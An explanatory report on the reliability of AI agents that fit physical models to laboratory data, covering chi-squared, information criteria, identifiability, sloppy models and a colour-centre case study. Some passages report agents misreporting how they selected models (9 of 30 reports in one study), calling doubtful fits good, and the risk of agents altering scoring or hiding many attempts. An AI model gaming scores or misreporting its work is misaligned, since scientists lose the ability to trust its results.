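# Reliability of AI agents that fit physical models to experimental data

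## How an agent fits a physical model to data

Fitting a physical model to data means finding the parameter values that make the model's equations match a measurement most closely. The terms of the equations represent physical processes, and the parameters are properties of the thing measured, such as a decay rate or a layer's thickness. Scientists fit a single model to learn those properties, or fit several models and compare them to learn which processes are involved.

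Research groups now use agents to fit physical models to data. An agent is a language model in a program that lets it search, write files, run code and act on the results. A run is one independent execution of an agent from the same starting material. Given a data file and a page of notes, an agent can look up equations that might explain the measurement, write code to fit them, and report which one fits best and what that means. The agent's report can look finished even if it uses a wrong equation, relies on code with a bug, or claims more than the data support.

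Older fitting software left the choice of model to a person. SasView, a package for neutron and X-ray scattering from nanoscale structures, offers 78 models; the user picks one, supplies starting values and judges the result. *SasAgent* (Ding and Do, 2025) lets users work with SasView through an agent but keeps much of this arrangement, including the user's choice of model. *From Data to Theory* (Alfred and Sundararaghavan, 2026) has the agent choose the form of the equation and the starting values, judge the fit, and decide whether to try again, steps that earlier workflows had left to people. Symbolic regression, which searches automatically through mathematical expressions, had already automated the choice of equation, but within a fixed search procedure. *ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) lets the agent choose the procedure as well.

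### Data, notes and candidate models

Consider an emitter, for instance a defect in a crystal, that a laser pulse has just excited. Its light fades as

I(t) = A exp(−γt) + B

where A is the brightness at the start, γ the decay rate and B a constant background. A detector counts the photons in 100 time bins, each 0.3 nanoseconds wide. Say A is 1,000 counts per bin, γ is 0.2 per nanosecond (a lifetime of 5 nanoseconds) and B is 5 counts. The scatter of a photon count is roughly its square root, so the first bin holds nearly 1,000 photons, give or take about 31, and the last about 8, give or take 3.

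The agent begins with the data file and whatever the scientist has written about it. In the workflow of Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, a single document describes the apparatus, the data, the physical constraints and the questions. For one dataset it warned that the detector's own response lasted about 370 picoseconds, and told the agent to drop roughly the first 500. An agent that overlooks such a line will fit the emitter's equation to bins whose shape comes partly from the detector. The sign would be a shifted γ and large residuals crowded into the first two bins. (A residual is the difference between a measured value and the fitted model's value at the same point.)

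Some of what an expert does at this stage is undocumented. In *Teaching an LLM agent to fit XRR curves with X-Ray Calc 3*, Penkov, Peng and Fu (2026) recorded an expert fitting X-ray reflectivity curves, which show how strongly a mirror reflects at each angle and so reveal its layers. They listed nine decisions the expert made, including how to scale, smooth and trim the curve, and found that the software's documentation did not specify how to make most of them. The expert always smoothed the curve once, but the group later switched smoothing off because of tests on synthetic data (data computed from a known model, with noise added).

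Next the agent assembles candidate physical models that could explain the data. For the fading light, these might be one exponential, or two exponentials with a shared background if there are two emitters. The agent of Kleidermacher and colleagues finds candidates by retrieving papers. The agent of Alfred and Sundararaghavan has no search tool for its basic fitting task, so the language model must recall the governing equation from training. If it cannot, the program halts.

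The agent's list of candidate models may not include the right one. Kleidermacher and colleagues' agent retrieved different papers from run to run, and its lists of candidates also varied. If the sample holds two emitters and the list contains only one-emitter models, the analysis will still select one of them as the best fit. That model's residuals may show the omission by staying above zero for ten bins and below zero for the next twenty, whereas noise alone would scatter them at random.

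### Plan and code

The plan sets the candidate models, the fitting method and the score that will rank the results. It should do this before any results exist, because an agent that can change the scoring can improve its score without improving its model. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, therefore freeze the scoring code before the search begins. Plans may also set some data aside for testing. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), the agent can see the validation experiment, and only an instruction stops it from fitting its model to that data. In Derner and colleagues' system, the software around the agent prevents it from accessing the test data.

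If the plan doesn't specify which data to use, the agent might fit each candidate model to a different selection. Suppose it fits one exponential to all 100 bins, but fits two exponentials to only 90 after dropping the bins that were hard to fit. The two-exponential model then has a lower misfit partly because it was fitted to fewer points. A reader can spot this if the results table shows different numbers of data points for the two models.

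The agent then writes the forward model, which is the code that computes what the instrument should record for given parameter values, and the code that fits it to the data. Kleidermacher and colleagues have the agent save these functions as a library before the analysis starts so that a scientist can inspect them. Even a short formula can be coded incorrectly. If an agent wrote exp(−t/γ) instead of exp(−γt), the optimiser would return γ = 5 instead of 0.2, because the code would have fitted a lifetime and labelled it a rate. The curve would match the data exactly as well as the correct formula's, so only a check against something outside the fit would reveal the error. At a rate of 5 per nanosecond, for example, almost all the light would be gone after one nanosecond, but the plotted data last much longer.

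### Optimising

The optimiser adjusts A, γ and B to improve a single number. The usual choice is the likelihood, the probability of the recorded data under the model, regarded as a function of the parameters. Photon counts follow the Poisson distribution. If bin i holds nᵢ photons and the forward model predicts μᵢ, the likelihood is

L = ∏ μᵢ^(nᵢ) exp(−μᵢ) / nᵢ!

with the product running over all bins. It rewards parameter values that make the observed counts probable.

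When the noise is Gaussian with known variance σᵢ², maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising chi-squared, the sum of squared residuals, each divided by its noise variance:

χ² = Σ (nᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Chi-squared measures each miss in units of the noise, so a miss of 30 photons adds little to chi-squared in the first bin and a great deal in the last. Cowan and Lista (2025), in *Statistics*, a review for the Particle Data Group, warn about bins with few counts. Code that uses the observed count as the variance divides by zero when a bin is empty, and its variance estimates are poor when counts are small. It also gives too much weight to bins whose counts are low by chance, which in the example would lower the background B by roughly one count in five. The Poisson likelihood avoids these problems.

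If the model and noise estimates are correct, chi-squared should be close to the number of degrees of freedom. Each residual, divided by its noise estimate and squared, averages 1, so 100 bins contribute 100, and each fitted parameter lowers the total by about 1. With three fitted parameters, that leaves 97 degrees of freedom. A chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom has mean K and variance 2K, so the standard deviation here is √194, and chi-squared should be about 97 ± 14. A fit in this range has reached the noise floor, the level at which residuals are no larger than the measurement noise.

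A value of 300 is more than 14 standard deviations above the expected value, which chance cannot explain. The model may lack a process, the code may contain an error, the optimiser may have stopped early, or the stated noise may be too small by a factor of about 1.8. A value of 40 also indicates a problem, because it is four standard deviations below the expected value and a model with three parameters cannot overfit the noise by that much. The likelier causes are noise estimates about 1.6 times too large or data smoothed before the fit.

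The figure of 97 degrees of freedom comes from subtracting the number of parameters from the number of points. Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010), in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, show that this subtraction is reliable only for linear models whose terms are independent. Their counterexample, A cos(Bx + C), has only three parameters but can pass through any set of points if B can grow without limit. They conclude that nobody should use reduced chi-squared, which is chi-squared divided by the degrees of freedom, for nonlinear models. Cowan and Lista, however, accept the subtraction for large samples under stated regularity conditions. The decay curve is nonlinear in γ, but some 17,000 photons determine its parameters so well that the model behaves almost linearly near the best fit, so 97 is a good approximation.

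Optimisers can also stop in the wrong place. Most of them move step by step towards a better score and halt when no small step helps, which may be at a local optimum when a better one exists elsewhere. For example, if the search for γ starts at 100 per nanosecond, the model's light has vanished before the middle of the first bin. Small changes in γ then don't affect the fit, and the optimiser may settle on a flat line with a chi-squared in the tens of thousands. That failure is obvious, but two optima with similar scores and different physical meanings are more dangerous because the wrong one can look like a good fit.

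Penkov and colleagues found two competing fits for a mirror of alternating cobalt and carbon layers. Their optimiser starts from random trial structures, which are determined by a number called the seed. With one seed, the agent found a roughness of 2.64 ångströms for carbon and 4.33 for cobalt. Two other seeds gave nearly the reverse, 5.7 for carbon and 2.75 for cobalt, so a report based on a single seed would have given only one of the two answers. The first fit scored 7.94 and the second 7.13, where lower is better, which seemed to favour the rougher carbon. Once the model included a thin carbon film on the mirror's surface, the fit with rougher cobalt scored slightly better, at 6.09 against 6.23.

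Those scores are called chi-squared but are defined differently, as a weighted average of squared relative differences between logarithms of reflectivity, multiplied by 1,000. This definition does not include noise variance. So neither a score of 7 nor the group's original threshold of 10 for accepting a fit can be compared with values on the scale where 100 points should give 97.

The standard remedy is to repeat the fit from many starting points. Kleidermacher and colleagues' agent used Latin hypercube sampling to spread the starting points across each parameter's full range, and Reed and colleagues' agent fitted each of 101 model structures from several starting points. The number needed depends on the problem. In Penkov and colleagues' work, the spread of answers estimated from three seeds was too low by a factor of about 2.5, and the estimate stabilized with five or more seeds.

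### Comparing candidates

An agent cannot choose between models by chi-squared alone because, as Andrae and colleagues point out, chi-squared always falls as a model grows more complex. Two exponentials with a shared background have five parameters and will fit the decay at least as well as one exponential with three, whatever the sample contains. Information criteria, most commonly AICc and BIC, are scores that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. Agents also report R², which has no such penalty, and sometimes the Bayesian evidence, which penalises complexity differently. In the table, k is the number of parameters, N the number of data points, n̄ the mean count, L̂ the highest likelihood the model reaches, and π(θ) the prior, a statement of which parameter values were plausible before the measurement.

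| Score | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 − Σ(nᵢ − μᵢ)² / Σ(nᵢ − n̄)² | Following the large swings in the data, regardless of the noise; 1 is a perfect match |
| AICc | 2k − 2 ln L̂ + 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1) | Expected accuracy on fresh data; lower is better |
| BIC | k ln N − 2 ln L̂ | Fit, with a charge per parameter that grows with the amount of data; lower is better |
| Bayesian evidence | Z = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ | Good predictions averaged over all the values the prior allows; higher is better |

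R² is the least useful measure of fit for a curve like this one, because the counts fall from nearly 1,000 to about 8 and any curve that follows the drop has a high R². A fit with a chi-squared of 97 would have an R² of about 0.997. A fit with a chi-squared of 300 would still have an R² of 0.99 if the misfit followed the same pattern as the noise.

The two information criteria, AICc and BIC, can disagree. With 100 points, moving from one exponential to two raises the penalty by about 4.4 under AICc and 9.2 under BIC. If the second exponential lowers −2 ln L̂ by 7, AICc selects two exponentials and BIC selects one. An agent that reports only one of these scores hides how close the choice between one and two emitters was.

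The evidence depends on the prior. Under a flat prior, widening a parameter's allowed range tenfold to include values where the model fits badly lowers the evidence tenfold for the same data. Cowan and Lista therefore advise showing how a result shifts under reasonable changes to the prior.

No score accounts for all the relevant physics. In one of Kleidermacher and colleagues' cavity experiments, the evidence favoured three or four emitters over two, but the extra emitters had lifetimes shorter than the detector's response time, so the agent rejected those models. An agent that ranked models only by evidence would have reported them, and the problem would have been visible in the table of fitted values but not in the ranking.

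### The report

The agent finishes by writing up what it did. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* specifies a delivery with the model file, the starting values and bounds, the fitted values, the errors on every experiment, and the physical assumptions, including every mechanism the agent added beyond the task text. A reader can use these to rerun the fit and see what the agent assumed.

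The agent's report can be wrong even when the fit is sound. Derner and colleagues checked the reports on 30 recommended models, one per run. Nine contained inaccurate or unsupported claims about how the agent had selected the model's structure. For the decay curve, the agent might report that it chose the two-emitter model by BIC when the log records only AICc calculations.

### Is the code right, is the model right, is the conclusion warranted?

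A good chi-squared settles none of these questions by itself, and evidence on one is easy to mistake for evidence on another.

The code is correct if it accurately implements the chosen equations. Tests with known inputs help check this, as do automatic gates like the one in Kleidermacher and colleagues' workflow, which checks that the required outputs exist, that the numerical results have converged and that the log contains no errors. These checks don't test whether the equations were the right choice. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models missed wrong assumptions in statistical programs they had written, and gained false confidence when the programs passed their unit tests.

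A model is right, for the purpose at hand, if its terms correspond to what happens in the sample. If the sample contains two emitters, a model with one exponential is wrong even when the code has no errors. If the emitters' decay rates are nearly equal, the single exponential will still fit at the noise floor, because the second emitter cannot be identified from the data. When residuals do stand out, Reed and colleagues note that it takes scientific judgement to decide whether they reflect noise or a fault in the fit, the model or the data.

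A conclusion is warranted if the data support it as worded. A single exponential fits these counts with a chi-squared of 97, so they do not require a second emitter, but the sample could still contain one that is too dim to distinguish from the noise.

An agent can call a fit good even when the fitted values are doubtful, as an example output from Ding and Do shows. Their agent fitted a flexible-cylinder model to neutron data from a polymer and called the fit good, citing an R² of 0.9479 and a reduced chi-squared of 0.90. But the fitted length was 100.0 ångströms, exactly the starting value the user had suggested, and the fitted radius was 7.6 ångströms with an uncertainty of 144 ångströms. Ding and Do note that this polymer needs a more specific model and that they meant only to demonstrate the software.

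## Why a good fit can come from the wrong model

A good fit shows that a model can reproduce the data, but other models, or other parameter values in the same model, may reproduce them equally well. This problem affects human analysts as much as agents. *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (2009) notes that a model with tens of parameters can take weeks of adjustment by hand before it roughly matches the data, and that even then the parameters usually can't be extracted reliably. An agent can do this adjusting for far more models than a person would try. The parameters remain just as hard to extract, and trying more models makes it more likely that a wrong one will fit well by chance.

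### Parameters that no amount of data can separate

An excited emitter can lose its energy by giving off a photon or by other routes, such as heating the crystal. Each route has its own rate, and the light fades at the sum of the two:

γ = γ_r + γ_nr

The decay rate γ is the sum of the radiative rate γ_r and the non-radiative rate γ_nr. In the decay curve of the previous section, γ is 0.2 per nanosecond. A radiative rate of 0.15 with a non-radiative rate of 0.05 gives exactly the same curve as 0.05 with 0.15, but the emitter turns 75% of its excitations into light in the first case and 25% in the second. The starting brightness A doesn't show which case is correct, because it also depends on the unknown share of the light that reaches the detector.

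In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) call a parameter structurally identifiable if any two parameter sets that give the same output must have the same value for it. By that definition, γ is identifiable and γ_r is not. In *Think before you fit*, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) describe the test as whether an analyst could recover the parameter from infinite data without noise.

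An optimiser will return a number for each rate anyway. Only the sum affects the fit, so a simple downhill search changes both rates by the same amount at every step. If it starts from 0.12 and 0.02, it ends at 0.15 and 0.05, and swapping the starting values swaps the results. The starting values alone determine the split between the rates. A fitted value that stays at its starting value, like the length of 100.0 ångströms in Ding and Do's example, may be a sign of the same problem.

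Preston and colleagues also describe a milder case. In the model exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t), swapping the two rates leaves the curve unchanged, so the data determine the two rates but not which one is θ₁. Requiring θ₁ to be the larger rate removes the ambiguity. Without that rule, two runs of an agent could find the same fit with the labels reversed, and averaging θ₁ over those two runs would give a rate that belongs to neither emitter.

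Software can find structurally non-identifiable parameters from the equations alone, before anyone takes data. Wieland and colleagues cite a method that found two groups of non-identifiable parameters in a 75-parameter model and rewrote the model within minutes. They no longer regard structural identifiability as a bottleneck for models built from ordinary differential equations. An agent could run such a check before its first fit, but it would have to repeat the check each time it changed the equations, which may be after every fit. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists failing to do this among the common mistakes. It also lists treating non-identifiability as a numerical fault, which might lead an agent to try one optimiser after another to no effect.

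### Parameters that these data cannot separate

Now suppose the sample holds two equally bright emitters with decay rates of 0.18 and 0.22 per nanosecond. Perfect data would reveal both rates. But with the example's 17,000 or so photons, fitting a single exponential raises the expected chi-squared by only about 0.2, which is too small to notice because chi-squared varies by about 14 from one dataset to the next. The rise is proportional to the number of photons, so a hundred times as many in every bin would increase it to about 20, enough for AICc or BIC to favour two exponentials most of the time.

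This is practical non-identifiability. Wieland and colleagues call a parameter practically non-identifiable if its confidence interval is infinite with the present data but becomes finite with enough further measurements of the same kind. According to *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024), practical non-identifiability can be fixed by less noise or more data, while structural non-identifiability needs a changed model or a new observable. An agent that confuses the two might recommend a longer exposure to separate γ_r from γ_nr, which cannot work because that problem is structural.

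Error bars don't reliably expose the problem. Fitting routines commonly calculate them from the curvature of the misfit at the best fit, which assumes that the model is linear nearby. Wieland and colleagues show that this method gives a finite interval for one parameter of a synthetic-biology model, even though the data place no lower limit on its value. Profile likelihood, explained in the section on checking methods, can reveal that the limit is missing.

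### Sloppy models

In models with many parameters, poorly determined values are common. In *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, Waterfall, Casey and colleagues call a model sloppy if its behaviour depends on a few "stiff" combinations of parameters, while other combinations can change by orders of magnitude with little effect. They measure this with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the misfit. Each eigenvector is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how steeply the misfit rises as that combination changes. In a sloppy model, the eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, typically over a factor of more than a million. A combination's effect on the model's output is proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue, so if the largest eigenvalue is a million times the smallest, the loosest combination must change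 a thousand times as much as the stiffest to have the same effect.

Their first example is a sum of exponentials from equal amounts of several radioactive elements. With measurements evenly spaced in the logarithm of time, and the logarithms of the rates as parameters, the Hessian is

H_ij = 2γ_iγ_j / (γ_i + γ_j)²

For rates of 0.18 and 0.22, the matrix has diagonal entries of 0.5 and off-diagonal entries of 0.495, so its eigenvalues are 0.995 and 0.005. The larger eigenvalue corresponds to raising both rates together. The smaller corresponds to raising one while lowering the other, and this change must be about 14 times as large to alter the curve equally. For a mixture of twelve common radionuclides, Waterfall and colleagues found that the largest and smallest eigenvalues differ by a factor of 10¹⁰. They used the correct model and complete data, so neither a wrong equation nor missing measurements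 can explain this spread. It arises because the exponentials have such similar shapes that changing some rates makes up for changing others.

Choosing different parameters sometimes removes sloppiness. Waterfall and colleagues show that a polynomial's coefficients are sloppy when it is written in powers of x, and that writing it in Legendre polynomials, whose shapes are distinct, eliminates the sloppiness entirely. But this is little help to someone who wants to know the decay rates themselves.

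Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* and found all of them sloppy. They calculated that even ideal data, with 100 times as many points as parameters and 10% uncertainty on each point, would leave many parameters in most of the models uncertain by more than 100%. They also describe an earlier fit of a 48-parameter model of cell signalling to 68 data points. The 95% confidence interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, but the model still made usefully precise predictions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

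So an agent's prediction from a sloppy model may deserve more trust than the parameter values in the same report. But Preston and colleagues warn that a parameter with no influence on the fitted data can become critical when the model is used under other conditions.

Different models can also fit the same data about equally well. *AutoSAS* (Sutherland, Ford and colleagues, 2025), which describes a program that fits scattering data automatically, notes that different material structures can produce identical or nearly identical scattering patterns. *AutoREC* (Jaberi, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about electrochemistry, where several circuits may fit the same impedance measurement about equally well. The AutoREC program, which uses reinforcement learning and contains no language model, changes a circuit step by step and stops once chi-squared falls below a threshold.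 Another circuit that the program never reached might also pass that threshold.

### The chance of admitting a useless term

Ties are one source of wrong models. Another is the number of attempts. Even a useless extra parameter can follow some of the noise. How often does the improvement in fit outweigh the penalty? Suppose the current model is correct and an agent adds one useless parameter, using AIC, which AICc approaches when there are many data points:

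1. AIC is 2k − 2 ln L̂. One more parameter adds 2, so AIC falls only if −2 ln L̂ drops by more than 2.
2. In a large dataset, the drop from a useless parameter follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable.
3. A standard normal variable lies more than √2, or 1.41, from zero with probability 0.157. That is the chance that AIC admits the useless parameter.
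4. With ten independent useless parameters, the chance of rejecting all of them is 0.843¹⁰, or 0.18. AIC therefore admits at least one 82% of the time.

Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023) derive the figure of 0.157 in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion* and illustrate it with 1,000 simulated datasets. A model with a useless term scored better than the same model without it in 12.8% of the datasets in one comparison and 13.8% in another.

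BIC adds a penalty of ln N for each parameter, which is 6.9 for 1,000 points, so an extra parameter is accepted only if it lowers −2 ln L̂ by more than that. A useless parameter does so with probability 0.0086, so the chance of accepting at least one of ten is about 8%. This protection depends on the noise estimate. If the agent assumes the noise is half its real size, each squared residual divided by its variance is four times too large, and so is every drop in −2 ln L̂. A drop that would be just over 1.73 (6.9/4) with the correct noise is then enough, and a useless parameter produces one that large 19% of the time.

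| Criterion | Noise estimate | Chance of admitting one useless term | Chance of admitting at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | Correct | 15.7% | 82% |
| AIC | Half the true value | 48% | 99.9% |
| BIC, 1,000 points | Correct | 0.86% | 8% |
| BIC, 1,000 points | Half the true value | 19% | 88% |

Correlated noise has a similar effect. If the noise is identical within each block of four neighbouring points, the 1,000 points contain only 250 independent ones. The fit then counts each chance match between the noise and a slowly varying useless term four times, and BIC again accepts at least one of ten such terms about 88% of the time. Estimating the noise level from the residuals would correct a noise figure that is too small, but not the effect of correlation.

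An agent can make many attempts with little effort. With 1,000 data points, the correct noise and 200 independent useless terms to try, BIC admits at least one term 82% of the time, the same rate as AIC with ten. This calculation doesn't apply directly to Reed and colleagues' search over 101 model structures, because the structures were related and some terms may have been real, but it suggests why the report should include the number of attempts. The admitted term will also look convincing, because its fitted value must lie at least 2.6 standard errors from zero to pass BIC. An agent could easily present that as separate evidence for the effect.

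The figures change in some common situations. If a term's size can't be negative, as with the brightness of an emitter, half of the chance improvements are ruled out because they would require a negative size, and the 82% falls to about 56%. The standard distribution doesn't hold for a second exponential, because its decay rate has no meaning when its brightness is zero. In that case, an analyst can estimate the rate of false admissions by simulating data from the simpler model and fitting both models to it.

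### When no candidate is right

The calculation above assumed that the correct model was on the list, and least squares makes a similar assumption. *A Primer on Bayesian Parameter Estimation and Model Selection for Battery Simulators* (Kuhn, Adachi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual justification for least squares requires a single true parameter set and noise that is independent from point to point. Ordinary optimisers don't check whether the model suits the data, so they can return precise-looking parameters even when it doesn't.

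An information criterion such as AIC only ranks the candidates against each other. Suppose two models with three parameters each have chi-squared values of 300 and 320, where 97 would be normal. AIC favours the first by 20, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000 to one, although the data rule out both. AutoSAS can therefore label a dataset "none of the above" when no candidate passes a goodness-of-fit threshold.

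More data won't correct a list of candidate models that are all wrong. In *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019) measure how far each model's predicted distribution of data lies from the real one. On average, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between two wrong models grows in proportion to the number of observations, in favour of the closer one. With consistent criteria, a class that includes BIC, the probability of choosing the worse model approaches zero as observations accumulate. But closeness is measured only on the predicted data, so the closest model can still contain terms for processes that don't occur in the sample.

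Statisticians call the remaining difference between a model at its best parameter values and the real system the model discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to include it in the fit. In the notation of *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021), the expected measurement under conditions x is

μ(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x)

where η is the physical model, θ its parameters and δ the discrepancy, with measurement noise on top. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented δ by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that lets the analyst state how smooth the discrepancy should be. If the analyst leaves δ out, the fit distorts θ to make up for the missing physics.

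The lecture slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) illustrate the method with a simple machine, modelled as a straight line through the origin. In a version with numbers invented for this report, the machine's true output is 0.65x − 0.02x², where x is the effort put in and the second term is a loss to friction that the model omits. An analyst takes 100 measurements, evenly spread between x = 0 and x = 4, each uncertain by 0.1, and fits the line βx. The best slope is about 0.59, with a standard error of 0.004, which puts it 14 standard errors below the true efficiency of 0.65. The fit would still pass an ordinary test, because the omission adds only about 13 to a chi-squared that should be 99 ± 14. With 10,000 measurements the misfit would be obvious, but the slope would still be 0.59, with a standard error of 0.0004.

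Papers disagree on whether adding a discrepancy term corrects the parameter estimates. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) reports a case where it helped. The data were simulated from a blood-flow model, and the fitted model lacked one of that model's parameters. The bias in the fitted resistance grew as the missing parameter grew, while a fit with a discrepancy term gave reasonable uncertainties throughout. By contrast, *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) cites work by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan in which the estimates stayed biased, and only knowing the form of the discrepancy beforehand reduced the bias. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) explains that this is another identifiability problem, because a flexible δ can absorb effects that belong to θ. In the machine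 example, a slope of 0.65 with a downward-curving δ gives the same output as a slope of 0.59 with a different δ. The analyst needs outside knowledge to choose between them, for instance that friction vanishes at small effort. An agent that adds a discrepancy term without such knowledge may get more realistic error bars but shouldn't expect to recover the right efficiency.

### Undisclosed analysis choices

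An agent could have reported more results than the number of models it fitted suggests. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish running many tests and reporting the best from running one test whose details depend on the data. The second practice also inflates the rate of false findings, because different data would have led the analyst to a different test that seemed just as reasonable. Their examples come from psychology, where researchers chose which participants to exclude or which interaction to test after seeing the results.

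Curve fitting offers similar choices. An agent might drop the first two time bins or the first three, fix the background or fit it, and use the Poisson likelihood or chi-squared. Those choices alone allow eight analyses of one model. Suppose the agent sees a bump near the start of the residuals and keeps the third bin because a second emitter would explain the bump. If the bump had been elsewhere, the agent might have dropped the third bin as contaminated by the detector. Its log contains only one fit for each model, with no sign of a search.

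A reader who knows how many terms the agent tried can raise the standard of evidence accordingly. To keep the chance of admitting any useless term below 5%, the reader would require each term to lower −2 ln L̂ by at least 7.9 if the agent tried ten useless terms, and by at least 13.4 if it tried 200. The reader can't make this correction if the report shows only the winning model. Choices that depended on the data are harder to count, because they include analyses that the agent would have run only if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken could only infer what human analysts would have done with other data, but researchers can test the same agent on many synthetic datasets that contain no second emitter and count how often it reports one.

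Gelman and Loken add that these problems would matter much less with large real effects, large samples and little measurement error. Many physics measurements come closer to meeting these conditions than the psychology experiments they discuss. If adding a second emitter lowers chi-squared by 500, the improvement will remain significant after any reasonable correction for the number of attempts, provided that the noise estimate is sound and no instrumental effect produces the same shape. The risk of being misled is greatest for weak features near the noise floor.

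### What can break a tie

Physicists can use physical constraints, prior knowledge and new experiments to distinguish between models that fit equally well, but each of these works only under certain conditions.

A constraint helps choose between tied models if one of them violates it. Conservation of energy rules out a motor model that creates energy, such as the one in the section on controlled experiments, however well it fits. Requiring rates to be positive doesn't separate 0.15 + 0.05 from 0.05 + 0.15, since both splits satisfy it. It only restricts γ_r to between 0 and 0.2.

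Prior knowledge can determine how the total decay rate γ divides into radiative and non-radiative rates if it comes from a relevant measurement. If an earlier experiment on the same emitter gave a radiative rate of 0.15 ± 0.01, then the non-radiative rate is about 0.05 ± 0.01. The decay curve gives only the sum of the two rates, so the division depends entirely on the earlier experiment. Wieland and colleagues warn that informative priors can mask non-identifiability and should be used only when they rest on real knowledge of the system. An agent that takes the radiative rate from a paper about a different crystal would report an equally narrow uncertainty without evidence to justify it. When no trustworthy value exists, *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) suggests merging the unidentifiable parameters into an identifiable one. For the emitter,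 that means reporting γ without dividing it into the two rates.

New experiments can distinguish between models that fit the existing data equally well if the models predict different results. Measuring the fraction of excitations that produce a photon would separate the two splits, because one predicts 75% and the other 25%. Counting coincidences, when two detectors fire together, can separate one emitter from two even when their decay rates are equal. A single emitter gives off at most one photon after a short laser pulse, so it should almost never trigger both detectors, whereas two emitters sometimes will. Wieland and colleagues recommend choosing measurement conditions for which the parameter values that fit the present data make widely different predictions.

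Gutenkunst and colleagues found that measuring the parameters of a sloppy model one at a time gives reliable predictions only if the measurements are both precise and complete. One poorly known parameter often makes the predictions unreliable, so they recommend designing experiments around the prediction of interest. For models with missing physics, *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) suggests fitting several outputs or operating conditions together, which helps to distinguish the effects of the parameters from those of the missing physics. An agent with only one data file can propose these experiments, but it can't choose between explanations that fit equally well until someone carries them out.

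Statistical theory gives the chance of an error for a known procedure, but it can't predict which procedure an agent will follow, so theory alone can't establish how often agents make these mistakes. An agent might run an identifiability check that a busy scientist would skip, or it might try 200 terms and report only the one selected by BIC. Measuring how often agents make these mistakes requires records of their work on real data and tests with known answers.

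## Case reports: agents analysing real laboratory data

Kleidermacher and colleagues had their agent reanalyse three optics experiments that people in their laboratory had already analysed and published. The agent ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It searched the literature, wrote a plan and a library of code, then fitted and ranked its candidate models. The three analyses took about 5, 9 and 60 hours and cost roughly $30, $50 and $225.

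All three experiments concern colour centres, which are crystal defects that absorb and emit light much as single atoms do. Each colour centre sits in a cavity, a structure that traps light of particular wavelengths. When the cavity's wavelength matches the colour centre's, the colour centre releases its energy faster, so its light fades sooner. Colour centres used to build quantum networks would ideally be identical, but real ones differ in wavelength, position and how strongly they couple to the cavity. Physicists can't measure these differences directly, so they infer them by comparing models.

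### Two emitters in a diamond cavity

The diamond experiment used tin-vacancy centres in a narrow diamond beam, where a row of holes forms the cavity. The experimenters recorded 110 decay curves as they gradually shifted the cavity's wavelength from 622.37 to 618.79 nanometres. A tin-vacancy centre emits mainly at two wavelengths, from the C and D transitions. Both transitions start from the same excited state, so when the cavity speeds up either one, the light at both wavelengths fades faster.

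The agent used this formula for the total decay rate of one emitter:

γ_tot = γ₀ + g_C²κ / [(ω_cav − ω_C)² + (κ/2)²] + g_D²κ / [(ω_cav − ω_D)² + (κ/2)²]

Here γ₀ is the decay rate without the cavity's contribution, ω_cav is the cavity's frequency, ω_C and ω_D are the frequencies of the two transitions, g_C and g_D are their coupling strengths, and κ is the rate at which the cavity loses light. Each fraction peaks where the cavity's frequency matches that of a transition. At the C peak, the cavity adds 4g_C²/κ to the decay rate. With several emitters, the decay curve is a sum of exponentials, one per emitter, each weighted by that emitter's share of the light.

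In *Quantum Nanophotonic Interface for Tin-Vacancy Centers in Thin-Film Diamond* (Lee, Kleidermacher and colleagues, 2025), human analysts fitted each decay curve separately and then fitted peaks to the resulting rates. The agent began the same way but then fitted all 110 curves jointly with one set of emitter parameters. A dim emitter adds little to any single curve, but a joint fit can still detect it because its decay rate has to rise and fall in a definite pattern as the cavity passes the emitter's two frequencies.

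The agent compared five candidates: one, two, three or four independent emitters, and two emitters that influence each other through the cavity. It chose two independent emitters and reported their Purcell factors, which are how many times faster the cavity makes emission through a given transition. For the C transition, it found 22.8 ± 0.5 for the brighter emitter and 1.83 ± 0.16 for the dimmer one, while Lee and colleagues had found 26.2 ± 1.5 and 1.1 ± 0.4. The published analysis already included the second emitter, and the agent added a more precise estimate of its coupling.

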